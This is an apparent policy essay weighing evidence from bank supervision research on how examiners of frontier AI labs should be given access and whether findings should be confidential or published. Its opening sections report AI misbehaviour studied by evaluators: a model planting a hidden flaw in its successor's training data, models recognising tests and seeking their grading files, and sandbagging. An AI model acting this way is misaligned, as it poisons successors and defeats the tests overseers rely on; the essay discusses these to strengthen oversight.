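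Most outside evaluators have had much less than that. Some got no access before a model's release, others got less than a week, and a few had more than 20 working days. The evaluators often received the model in its final form.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because much can go wrong before a model is finished. One danger it describes is a model corrupting its successor. For example, a lab might use a model to prepare training data for the next one, and the model might plant a hidden flaw in that data. Tests before the first model's public release might come after it had planted the flaw, and the new model could pass its own tests unless the evaluators knew where to look. The best evidence would be in the training data and the records of what the first model did inside the lab.

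Safeguards also fail in ways that have little to do with the model. A monitoring system might not cover every place where the lab runs AI agents, or staff might ignore its alarms. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the model will not discover either problem.

Models' ability to recognise tests, which Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness, makes the problem worse. In a talk summarised by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), said that awareness rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they induced it.

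An invented example shows how much evidence a tester loses when models recognise the test. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models that do not recognise it, and safe models always pass. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent. If they recognise it half the time and then behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. If they always recognise it, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

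Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that AI testing should account for strategic reasoning by models, and recommend using game theory to check whether a test result supports a claim of safety. Evaluators inside a lab can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use, and read the reasoning it writes down. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research organisation IAPS, that reasoning is the source of much of what researchers know about sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards designs without readable reasoning. It also thinks that outside evaluators, including the government's CAISI, lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing. Being part of the government does not by itself give an evaluator access to more than the finished model.

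Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could. But it argues that spotting models that scheme against their developers takes different skills, which a specialist can use at several labs. Apollo would gain work if more labs admitted embedded evaluators, though its argument applies equally to government examiners. The argument depends on several labs taking part, which a legal duty would ensure more reliably than a series of voluntary agreements.

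Evaluators also have secrets to protect. An unpublished test is much less useful if the lab learns its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore calls for protecting both sides. Evaluators' secrets are harder to protect when they work inside a lab on its computers, whoever employs them.

### Does confidentiality make people candid?

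Bank supervisors say that banks tell them more because what they say stays confidential. An AI company itself would plausibly do the same. In autumn 2026 Anthropic showed METR evidence that it then refused to publish, and it might well have shown METR less without the right to redact. Bucknall and colleagues also see developers' worries about privacy and security as an obstacle to outside access.

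The evidence from banks is weaker than it looks. DeYoung and colleagues found that examiners uncover bad news, but this does not show that secrecy made anyone more forthcoming, because examiners can compel answers. Secrecy also has a purpose at banks that it lacks at AI labs, which have no depositors to reassure. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite a theory that people use deposits like cash only as long as they don't have to worry about the loans behind them.

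Employees have a different worry, which is that their employer could fire them. Keeping a report from the public does not protect them from that.

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment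 to safety* (2026). Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said the IT department had not removed her access when she asked.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. They said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

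OpenAI rejected this account. It said in a public statement, which appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which leaves open whether that work was part of the case. In an internal memo, the company said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

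Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of the violations. The three feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI signed up in November. Their other fear, that OpenAI would give auditors narrower access, looks better founded after Apollo's complaint. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who don't know which conversations are allowed have a reason to say less to an evaluator, though nobody has measured how much less.

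OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for discussions with employees, which may make the rules clearer. But the attestation rule in Apollo's agreement creates a new risk for anyone who tells Apollo bad news. If Apollo asked OpenAI to attest to a remark, OpenAI would learn what Apollo had heard and, if the team was small, could probably guess who had said it.

Staff have firmer legal protection when they talk to a government examiner than when they talk to a private evaluator. Federal law forbids an insured bank to fire employees for telling a banking agency about possible violations of law. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at AI labs who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but private evaluators are not on that list. Legislators could add them, but could not so easily give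 them an examiner's power to require answers under oath, which lets employees disclose information without having volunteered it.

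## Does closer supervision make banks take less risk?

Closer supervision usually makes banks take less risk, according to the most careful studies. Banks that get more attention from government supervisors tend to have fewer bad loans and steadier earnings than similar banks that get less. Many of the researchers work for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in the answer and gives them confidential records that outsiders cannot check. But the studies use different methods and cover different periods and countries, and most reach the same conclusion.

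### Why a simple comparison misleads

Supervisors probably spend more time at banks where they see trouble, so simply comparing examiners' hours at each bank with later failures would make supervision seem to cause failures. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that examinations more than doubled in frequency and length in the run-up to a failure. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had already faced public enforcement action, against 35 per cent of the banks that did not fail.

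This pattern can hide a real benefit. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, warn that a simple estimate can even have the wrong sign, so that extra supervision seems to cause the distress it is preventing. Estimates can also overstate the benefit. Manela (2018) points out that a bad economy can make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time, so a researcher who overlooked the economy would attribute too much of the added risk to the reduced supervision.

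The outcome is also hard to measure. As Tarullo observes, nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators rely on proxies such as its capital. Researchers similarly use bad loans, swings in earnings and the share of money in risky investments.

To get around the first problem, researchers look for banks that received closer or looser supervision for reasons unrelated to their health. An office move in 1983 is an unusually clean example.

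### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank for the 9th district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in September 1983 with a few months' notice.

Thirty-seven of the 48 employees in its supervision division, including the chief, resigned rather than go. Nearly all of the eleven who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two had worked in the field as supervisors, and they divided the district between them along the Red River. The district covered 550,000 square miles and had almost 500 thrifts.

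*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) treats the office's move to Dallas as a natural experiment, because the reason for the move had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move until their influence declined. The official justification was largely that Dallas had a better airport. The 9th district lost its supervisors, but the rules for federally chartered thrifts stayed the same across the country.

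Replacing the supervisors took more than two years. The Reagan administration ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983, which discouraged recruitment. In the year after the move, examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent, and many of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. In the 1984 fiscal year, 43 per cent of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share.

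Congress had recently given thrifts an unusual opportunity to take risks by letting them put much more money into commercial property, land development and construction, which most of their managers knew little about. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore measured risk as the share of a thrift's assets in loans for these purposes and in subsidiaries that did business the thrift itself was not allowed to do.

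At the end of 1982, before the move, the average share was 9.80 per cent in the 9th district and 7.31 per cent elsewhere. To estimate the effect of losing supervisors, a researcher can calculate how much each group changed and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing the groups only after the move would include the older gap in the estimate. Comparing the 9th district only with its own past would include changes that its thrifts might have made anyway, since thrifts everywhere had just gained new freedoms.

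In the table below, the starting shares are real. The later ones are invented, but they fit the estimate that Kandrac and Schlusche obtained.

| Share of assets in riskier property investments | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts in the 9th district | 9.80% | 15.28% | +5.48 points |
| Thrifts elsewhere | 7.31% | 7.81% | +0.50 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 4.98 points |

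The rise was half a point at thrifts elsewhere, and it would probably have been the same in the 9th district if its supervisors had stayed. The other 4.98 points of the district's rise are the estimated effect of losing them. The estimate fell to 3.26 points when Kandrac and Schlusche allowed for differences in local economies and in the thrifts themselves. Both estimates are averages over the period up to mid-1985. The effect kept growing and passed 7 points by the end of that year.

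The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can prove this, but Kandrac and Schlusche tested the most likely alternatives. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the office moved. Oil could have explained the later difference, since Texas and Louisiana depended on it, so they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered just as little. Arkansas thrifts still increased their risky share by about 5 percentage points more than Missouri thrifts. Texas thrifts, which had a reputation for recklessness, were no worse than others in the district. Thrifts with plenty of capital reacted much like those with little, so desperation does not explain the result. Similar commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors, showed no significant change.

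The timing of the recovery is also consistent with closer supervision limiting risk. In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent the 9th a total of 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Enforcement actions rose sharply, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The district's thrifts stopped increasing their risk relative to thrifts elsewhere, even though the visiting staff had no previous knowledge of the firms they were examining.

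An extra 7 per cent of assets in risky property was a lot, because by the mid-1980s the average thrift had tangible capital worth less than 1 per cent of its assets. Losing a tenth of that extra investment would mean a loss of 0.7 per cent of assets, which would wipe out most of the thrift's capital.

The danger was hard to see in the accounts. Thrifts in the 9th district grew about 15 to 20 per cent faster than others, yet their reported capital ratios improved slightly. The improvement came from permitted accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to other thrifts. An outsider who relied on the reported ratio would have thought the unsupervised thrifts were becoming safer.

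Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 more thrifts to fail, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They projected this from how well the same kinds of risk predicted failure in other districts. They also found that each failure cost more in the 9th district, by about 30 per cent of the thrift's assets after adjustments. That comparison is weaker than the one for risk-taking because it has no figures from before the move.

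The experiment shows what happens when supervision almost disappears, so it is weaker evidence about smaller changes, such as the 30 per cent staff cut the Federal Reserve has reportedly planned. It also cannot separate the effect of finding problems from the effect of fixing them. In the thrift system, examiners checked the books, while supervisors judged the results and demanded corrections. Most of those who resigned were on the supervisors' side, but examinations fell as well.

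### Similar banks, different amounts of attention

Other researchers have studied smaller differences in supervision, among banks that always had supervisors. One such difference depends on where a bank is located. The Federal Reserve has twelve districts whose borders have barely changed since its founding, and supervisors in each district concentrate on the largest banks there. At the end of 2014, the largest banking group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore get more attention from supervisors in St Louis than in New York.

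*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) confirmed from supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 that the top-ranked banks in each district received at least twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and other characteristics would predict. It then matched each top-ranked bank with two similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

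The top banks' share of bad loans was about a quarter lower, but the difference was only marginally significant. Their earnings were about 40 per cent less volatile, and the evidence for this was stronger. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The gap between the two groups widened in recessions, when bank failures do the most harm.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that supervision need not cost banks much. But matching can only account for what researchers can measure. A bank that dominates its region may have loyal customers and less need to take risks, and Hirtle and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule this out. They also cannot say how the extra hours of supervision reduced risk. They suggest that supervisors may strengthen the position of a bank's own risk managers, or pass on good practice from one bank to another.

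Healthy banks qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every year only if their assets are below a threshold, which Congress raised from $250 million to $500 million in 2006. A healthy bank with $300 million in assets needed an annual examination in 2005 but not in 2007. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks just above and just below the threshold between 1994 and 2012, and used the changes in the threshold to rule out other effects of size.

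On average, crossing the threshold changed the interval between examinations by about 100 days. Rezende and Wu estimate that examining a bank 100 days sooner reduced the share of its loans that were bad by 0.64 percentage points, from an average of about 1 per cent. It also raised the bank's annual return on its owners' money by 1.68 percentage points, from an average of about 12 per cent. More frequent examinations did not change the interest banks earned on their loans, so the higher profits probably came from smaller losses.

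The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate may be too large. It would be surprising if a visit three months earlier removed more than half of a typical bank's bad loans, when Hirtle and colleagues found a smaller proportional effect from roughly twice the attention. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”*, also objected to the title of an earlier draft, arguing that evidence from small American banks does not support general conclusions about large banks or other countries.

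Eisenbach and colleagues studied the Federal Reserve's records of supervisory hours, using three reasons why a bank might get more or fewer hours: how much attention other banks in its district needed, whether it ranked among the district's largest, and whether it was due for an examination that year. They estimate that doubling the hours at a bank reduces its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. At banks with either of the two worst ratings, the estimated reduction is 8 points.

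Severe stress means failure or one of those two ratings, so supervisors partly decide the outcome. But the effects were similarly large for outright failure and for very low profits, which supervisors control less directly. The study is not fully independent of the other two, because it borrows the ranking idea from Hirtle and colleagues and uses the same kind of timetable rule as Rezende and Wu.

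In the model, bank distress during the financial crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10 per cent lower if the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with the staff it had in 2014. After 2008, supervisors shifted their attention towards the largest banks. Risk fell at those banks but rose by more at smaller ones. The Federal Reserve might still have been right to make this shift, because the failure of a giant bank does more damage. An AI authority that put nearly all its examiners into the three or four leading labs would face the same trade-off.

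### What changes after an inspection

Inspections in Portugal show in more detail how supervision can work. Inspectors examined banks' loans on site in 2012 and 2013, after the country's bail-out, according to Central Banking's *Tough inspections help cut zombie lending, paper finds*. At the time, banks had a motive to keep lending to "zombie" firms, which were no longer viable. A new loan let the firm keep paying interest on the old one, so the bank could put off admitting its loss.

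Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, found that a bank became 20 per cent less likely to refinance zombie firms after an inspection, and that the firms then defaulted immediately. They argue that inspectors forced the bank to recognise the loss, so it no longer had a reason to hide it. In an earlier version, they reported that banks changed their lending only in the sectors inspectors had covered. The inspections corrected particular loans but do not seem to have made the banks more careful in general.

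Research on Italy by Passalacqua and colleagues fits this account. Correia and colleagues report in their literature review that banks there were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing after an unexpected examination. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the Bank of Italy chose which banks to examine partly at random, so the examined banks should not have been in worse shape than the rest.

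In both countries, reported losses or defaults rose at first after an inspection because the inspection had revealed them. A reader of the published figures could easily have concluded that inspected banks were riskier.

The same problem affects the accounts that investors rely on. American banks become much more likely to revise their published financial statements just after an examination. In banks that later failed, these revisions account for up to half of the fall in reported capital over the five years before failure. Correia and colleagues conclude that supervision partly produces the hard information supervisors use to decide whether to close a bank. Public figures about a bank are therefore more reliable because examiners have checked them in private, which complicates any comparison between public disclosure and private examination.

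Correia and colleagues also tested whether stricter supervision changed how banks fared in the crisis that began in 2007. Federal and state examiners take turns at some banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Whether a bank got a federal or state examiner early in the crisis depended on the calendar. The first examination had lasting effects because supervisors soon became so busy that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

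Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) report results for about 3,600 banks in slides for a February 2026 conference. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 per cent. Among banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed more than a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9 per cent of their assets. The estimates of speed and cost are less certain because they rest on only 116 failures.

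This looks like the opposite of what happened in the 9th district, where a lack of supervision led to more failures, but the timing was different. In 1983 the thrifts had not yet made most of their bad loans, so supervisors could have prevented them. By 2008 the bad loans were already on the books, and strict examiners made banks admit it sooner. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of supervision unless one knows whether the bad loans had already been made.

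Strictness also had drawbacks. Lending at the strictly supervised banks grew by about 6 percentage points less between 2008 and 2013, and these banks had fewer branches and employees. Some of the missing loans would have gone to firms that could not repay, but lending also fell in categories with lower default rates.

Tomy (2026), who discussed the work at the conference, argued that it shows the value of stricter supervision, not of supervision itself, because every bank in the comparison had examiners. Tomy also noted that the work cannot show how strict examiners should be, and that a bank's fate should not depend on which examiner it gets.

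*The Death of a Regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, examines what happened after the United States abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient supervisor, and moved its firms to other agencies. According to Correia and colleagues, Granja and Leuz found that stricter supervision led banks to correct weaknesses in their management and lending practices, and that the banks then lent more. Strict supervision therefore does not always reduce lending, and may do so mainly in a crisis, when banks have little capital to spare.

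In a newer study, described in the previous section, Beyhaghi and colleagues compared banks' actual ratings with those predicted from public data. They also looked at what the banks did next. Banks that examiners rated one grade worse than predicted had assets about 6 per cent smaller a year later than they would otherwise have been, and slightly higher capital ratios. Banks with unexpectedly good ratings went on to have slightly more bad loans.

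This evidence is weaker than that from the rotating examiners because banks were not assigned their ratings at random. Examiners may have given a poor rating because they knew of a problem that would have slowed the bank's growth anyway. Tomy adds that the gap between actual and predicted ratings also includes noise and anything the prediction left out. Examiners' conversations with managers, which outsiders cannot observe, could matter more than the rating.

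### The case for private monitoring

The best-known evidence against relying on official supervisors comes from a survey of bank regulation in more than 100 countries, which James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine conducted in the early 2000s. They concluded that banking systems did better where rules forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave private investors the means and motive to monitor the banks. Giving officials more power did not produce the same benefits.

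In a 2005 summary that Rezende and Wu quote, Levine wrote that in most countries "strengthening official supervisory powers will make things worse, not better." He said that stronger powers held back the development of banking and increased corruption in lending. He made an exception for countries with the world's best political institutions.

The finding is relevant here because it compares official power with private monitoring, which is closer to the choice between confidential examination and public audit than anything in the other studies. An obvious explanation for the corruption result is that an official who can privately decide whether a bank survives can sell it favorable treatment or direct its loans to friends.

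But this method has a weakness that the later studies were designed to avoid. Governments tend to strengthen supervision after a crisis, as the United States did in 2010, so countries with troubled banks may end up with powerful supervisors, just as troubled banks end up with more examiners. Countries also differ in their courts, politics and wealth, and a survey can only partly adjust for these differences. The survey also recorded what supervisors were legally allowed to do, which may differ from what they did. The studies within one country compare banks that are subject to the same law but receive different amounts of attention from supervisors.

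Both sets of results can be true. More hours from competent supervisors may make American or Portuguese banks safer, while giving new powers to officials in a corrupt state makes its banks worse. Every bank in Rezende and Wu's study was under official supervision, so their result does not refute Levine.

Private monitoring of banks also has advantages that a public audit of an AI lab would lack. Bond investors can read a balance sheet, and they lose money if they overlook a danger. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no investment in the lab and little ability to judge an evaluator's report.

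### How far this applies to AI labs

Together, these studies give good reason to think that firms behave more carefully when capable supervisors with legal powers spend more time on them. The finding holds for thrifts in the 1980s, small banks, fairly large banking groups and, on narrower questions, banks in southern Europe. No single estimate is reliable enough to apply to another industry, but the general finding is more credible because studies using different methods agree.

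The American and southern European studies all compare banks that had more supervision with banks that had less of the same kind, and nearly all of that supervision was confidential. None compares confidential examination with public audit. If the 9th district's supervisors had published everything they found, their departure might have done just as much harm, or more. The studies therefore support the view that supervisors' attention and authority reduce risk-taking, but they don't show whether secrecy added anything.

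These studies also do not show how much of the benefit depends on legal power. Bank supervisors can restrict a bank's growth or force it to correct its accounts, and Eisenbach and colleagues could not separate the hours supervisors spent watching banks from the hours they spent intervening. A private evaluator who spent as many hours at an AI lab might achieve much less without those powers. Evaluators can still have some effect without them, since Anthropic changed its 2025 sabotage report partly in response to METR's criticism.

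The thrifts of 1983 are probably the closest match to AI labs. They had just entered a business their managers did not understand, they were growing fast, and their published figures hid the danger. Examiners from other thrift districts, who had never visited these thrifts before, stopped the rise in risk within months. But those examiners knew what a bad property loan looked like. Examiners at an AI lab would have no comparable experience with models that deceive their developers.

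The effect of supervision would also be harder to measure at AI labs. Bank researchers can count unpaid loans, capital and failures in much the same way at thousands of firms, but AI labs have no equivalent measures that everyone accepts. Counts of safety incidents would have the problem seen in Portugal and Italy, because a lab with better monitoring would report more incidents. Test scores may be unreliable because models can recognise tests. Without better measures, nobody could say with confidence whether labs had become safer, even five years after governments sent in examiners.

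There are too few frontier labs to compare in groups. An authority could still learn a little about whether examination works by choosing at random which internal systems to examine at each lab, and later checking whether those systems had fewer serious flaws than the rest. The Portuguese results suggest they might, because banks improved only where inspectors had looked. For the same reason, an authority should not assume that a lab that fixes one monitoring system will check the others.

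The studies provide the least evidence about rare catastrophes, which are the main reason for supervising AI labs. Hirtle and colleagues could not use failures as an outcome because too few of the banks they compared had failed, and they had to leave out the very largest banks because those had no match. The evidence is mostly about ordinary losses. A bank with many bad loans is closer to failure, but nobody has shown that a lab with fewer small incidents is less likely to cause a disaster.

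Examiners also seem to be worse at predicting failures that are years away. In their slides, Correia and colleagues score predictions of bank failure on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For failures within a year, examiners' confidential ratings scored 0.96 and public financial data scored 0.94. For failures four to five years away, the ratings scored 0.66 and the public data scored 0.78. They call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". Tomy thinks that even predicting failure within a year is an easy test, because researchers have known since the 1960s that simple accounting ratios can predict bankruptcy over short periods. Tomy also suggests that examiners may give the worst rating only once a failure has become obvious.

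Experience may never settle whether closer supervision reduces risk at AI labs. Suppose there are six frontier labs, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that supervision would cut this to half a per cent. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe would be about 55 per cent without supervision and about 74 per cent with it. Because ten such years are more likely than not in both cases, they would be very weak evidence of whether supervision worked.

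## Do findings work better when they are secret or when they are published?

The studies of bank supervision leave open whether secrecy helps. The best evidence on publication comes from a 1989 change in American law and suggests that overseers act sooner and more often when the public can watch them. The main argument for secrecy, that firms tell an overseer more when nobody else will hear it, still rests mostly on theory. If both effects are real, the better arrangement depends on how much the overseer needs the firm's cooperation.

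### Why a weak bank might keep quiet

A bank supervisor relies partly on information that the bank hands over. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that publishing examination results would therefore make this information harder to collect. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explained why. A bank that reveals a problem already has to deal with its supervisor, and if the supervisor publishes the problem, the bank also has to deal with the market's reaction. Only weak banks mind this, and they are the banks whose information the supervisor needs most.

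Legal powers only partly solve this difficulty, because examiners can compel answers only to the questions they think to ask.

Prescott and Slivinski also argue that secrecy works only if both the supervisor and the bank must keep the rating secret. Suppose five banks are rated 1 to 5, where 1 is best, and each may publish its rating. If none does, investors assume every bank has the average rating of 3. The banks rated 1 and 2 gain by publishing. Investors then know that the silent banks average 4, so the bank rated 3 publishes too, and then the bank rated 4. Only the worst bank stays silent, so investors can infer its rating. Allowing banks to publish therefore reveals nearly as much as requiring them to, which is how Prescott and Slivinski justify forbidding banks to disclose their ratings.

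Secrecy has its own drawback, because a supervisor that relies on firms to admit their problems cannot punish them too harshly. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, models a supervisor that keeps its results confidential, although investors can see when it intervenes. The supervisor has to be lenient to keep banks truthful, and investors allow for this leniency when they lend. A supervisor that publishes its results has to spend more on monitoring, and it demands too much capital because its requirements match banks' actual risks less closely. In the model, publication is better when the supervisor's own method of measuring risk is relatively inaccurate.

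### What publication adds, and what else it can cost

In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) identify two benefits of publishing the results. Investors who can see a bank's risks will charge it more for funding, which limits the damage the bank can do and may deter it from taking the risks at all. Publication also puts pressure on the supervisor, since outsiders can ask what it did about the banks that failed its test. This pressure would exist even if investors learned nothing new from the results.

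Against these benefits they set four costs, all of which arise because banks and investors change their behaviour when information becomes public.

Publishing findings can stop banks from making arrangements to protect each other. Suppose that one bank's assets will turn out to be worth $1.4 billion and another's $0.8 billion, and that a bank worth less than $1 billion suffers further damage, such as a run. Before anyone knows which bank is which, they can agree to share, so that each ends up with $1.1 billion and neither suffers the damage. Once a supervisor publishes the values, the stronger bank has no reason to agree.

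Disclosure can work better in a crisis. If the two banks were worth $1.1 billion and $0.7 billion, sharing would leave both below the threshold, but telling investors which bank is sound would at least save that one. According to Smith School of Business, Chaigneau's research similarly suggests that regulators should withhold details about individual banks in good times and release them when the whole system is in trouble.

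Publication can also lead managers to choose projects that look good quickly over ones that are worth more in the long run, because they expect investors to read the next set of results. Depositors may overreact to public news because each worries about what the others will do. Investors who can read the supervisor's results have less reason to do their own research, so the supervisor learns less from market prices.

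Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing stress-test results, because they think it makes the financial system as a whole more stable. They would limit the side effects by choosing carefully what to publish. According to Chicago Booth, they advise the Federal Reserve to publish each bank's exposures in detail but keep its test models secret, so that banks cannot prepare for the test.

### What happened when enforcement orders became public

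American regulators kept most enforcement orders against banks secret until 1989. In 1985 the FDIC proposed publishing them, but banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters it received supported the idea. In August 1989, after the wave of thrift failures, Congress required regulators to publish the orders. According to the Minneapolis Fed, some people expected runs on banks with large uninsured deposits, and others expected examiners to become less forthcoming about their conclusions.

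Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, used the change to compare secret orders with public ones. They identified the secret orders through later notices. When a regulator lifted an old order after 1989, it published a notice that named the bank and gave the order's original date. Using these notices and the later public orders, they found 1,105 banks that had received a serious order between 1985 and 1997, and matched them with 920 similar banks that had not. The method misses any order that began and ended before the law changed, so they went back only four years before it. For a later version they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 from the National Archives.

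Regulators issued more orders, and issued them earlier, according to the later version of the paper, which Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* summarises. The change was larger in counties where more newspapers circulated. Regulators there were 40 per cent more likely to issue an order than before the law, and intervened 31 per cent faster. This suggests that they were worried about their reputations, because a general toughening after the thrift crisis would have been less likely to vary with newspaper circulation.

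Some of the added effort went into appearances. The orders became 46 per cent longer, contained more boilerplate, and took about five and a half more years of education to understand. Regulators also relied more on signals the public could already see. Before the change, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank at the 25th percentile, and afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely. An AI authority in the same position might concentrate on risks that journalists already write about, even though the main reason to send examiners into a lab is to find hidden problems.

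Depositors reacted as the banks had feared, but less strongly. In the 2019 draft, total deposits at a bank under a published order fell by 7 per cent relative to deposits under secret orders, or by 3 to 5 per cent in comparisons between more closely matched banks. Uninsured deposits fell by about a quarter relative to similar banks with no order. Local newspapers covered only about a tenth of the orders, and withdrawals were much larger when they did.

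The effects on the banks themselves are harder to judge. Banks under published orders improved their capital and loan quality more than banks under secret orders did, but they were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail, and those that failed did so nearly nine months sooner. If these banks would have failed anyway, closing them earlier probably saved the insurance fund money, as it did in the crisis that began in 2007. If some could have recovered, publication made them fail by frightening depositors away. The study cannot show how many banks fall into each group.

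The 1989 law also raised the maximum penalties, and it came during a crisis. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, tested the main alternative explanations, including the crisis and competition from thrifts, and their results held. A larger limitation is that regulators published only their final orders and kept the underlying examination findings secret. The experiment therefore provides considerable evidence about how publicity affects enforcement, but very little about whether publishing findings would make banks less candid.

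### Correcting the public record in private

An examiner can give the public better information without publishing anything, by making the firm correct its own statements. Banks often revise their accounts after an examination, as the previous section described. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, asked whether this depends on who the examiner is.

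Costello and colleagues measured how lenient each state regulator was by comparing its confidential ratings with the ratings federal regulators gave the same banks. They then looked at corrections to banks' financial reports from 2001 to 2010, especially corrections of errors that had overstated a bank's capital. Banks with a strict state regulator were significantly more likely to issue corrections and reported lower income.

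According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the difference grew in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and shrank after 2008, when lenient regulators also became more careful. The increase in 2007 suggests that fear of causing a panic did not stop strict regulators from insisting on accurate accounts.

An AI authority could use the same method. For example, an examiner with the right powers could have made Anthropic correct its August 2026 statement about the speed of its research, nearly three months before METR's criticism appeared and without revealing any of the underlying data. The method works only if labs have to make public statements specific enough to be wrong.

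### Which reasons apply to AI labs

The fear of runs hardly applies to labs, since they have no depositors. Customers might leave after a bad finding, but one customer's departure gives the others little reason to follow. A lab that needs to raise money could suffer more, but fundraising takes months, so the lab would have time to respond. The argument about banks sharing risks has no obvious equivalent for labs either. However, Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that money leaving a bank after a published order went mainly to neighbouring banks. Customers who leave an examined lab may likewise move to one that nobody has examined, so publication would be fairer and safer if it covered every frontier lab.

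Trade secrets matter more at AI labs than at banks. Goldstein and Sapra mostly ignore them, arguing that competitors gain what a firm loses when its secrets leak, so society as a whole may lose little. This reasoning fails if the competitors' gain is dangerous. If details like those Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment speed up the race, and a faster race makes a catastrophe more likely, a leak puts everyone at greater risk.

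The same logic favours publishing other secrets. If a competitor learns how to monitor its agents better, the public gains even though the first lab loses an advantage. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, a label that could cover both kinds of secret. It would be better to decide whether to withhold a passage based on what a competitor could do with it.

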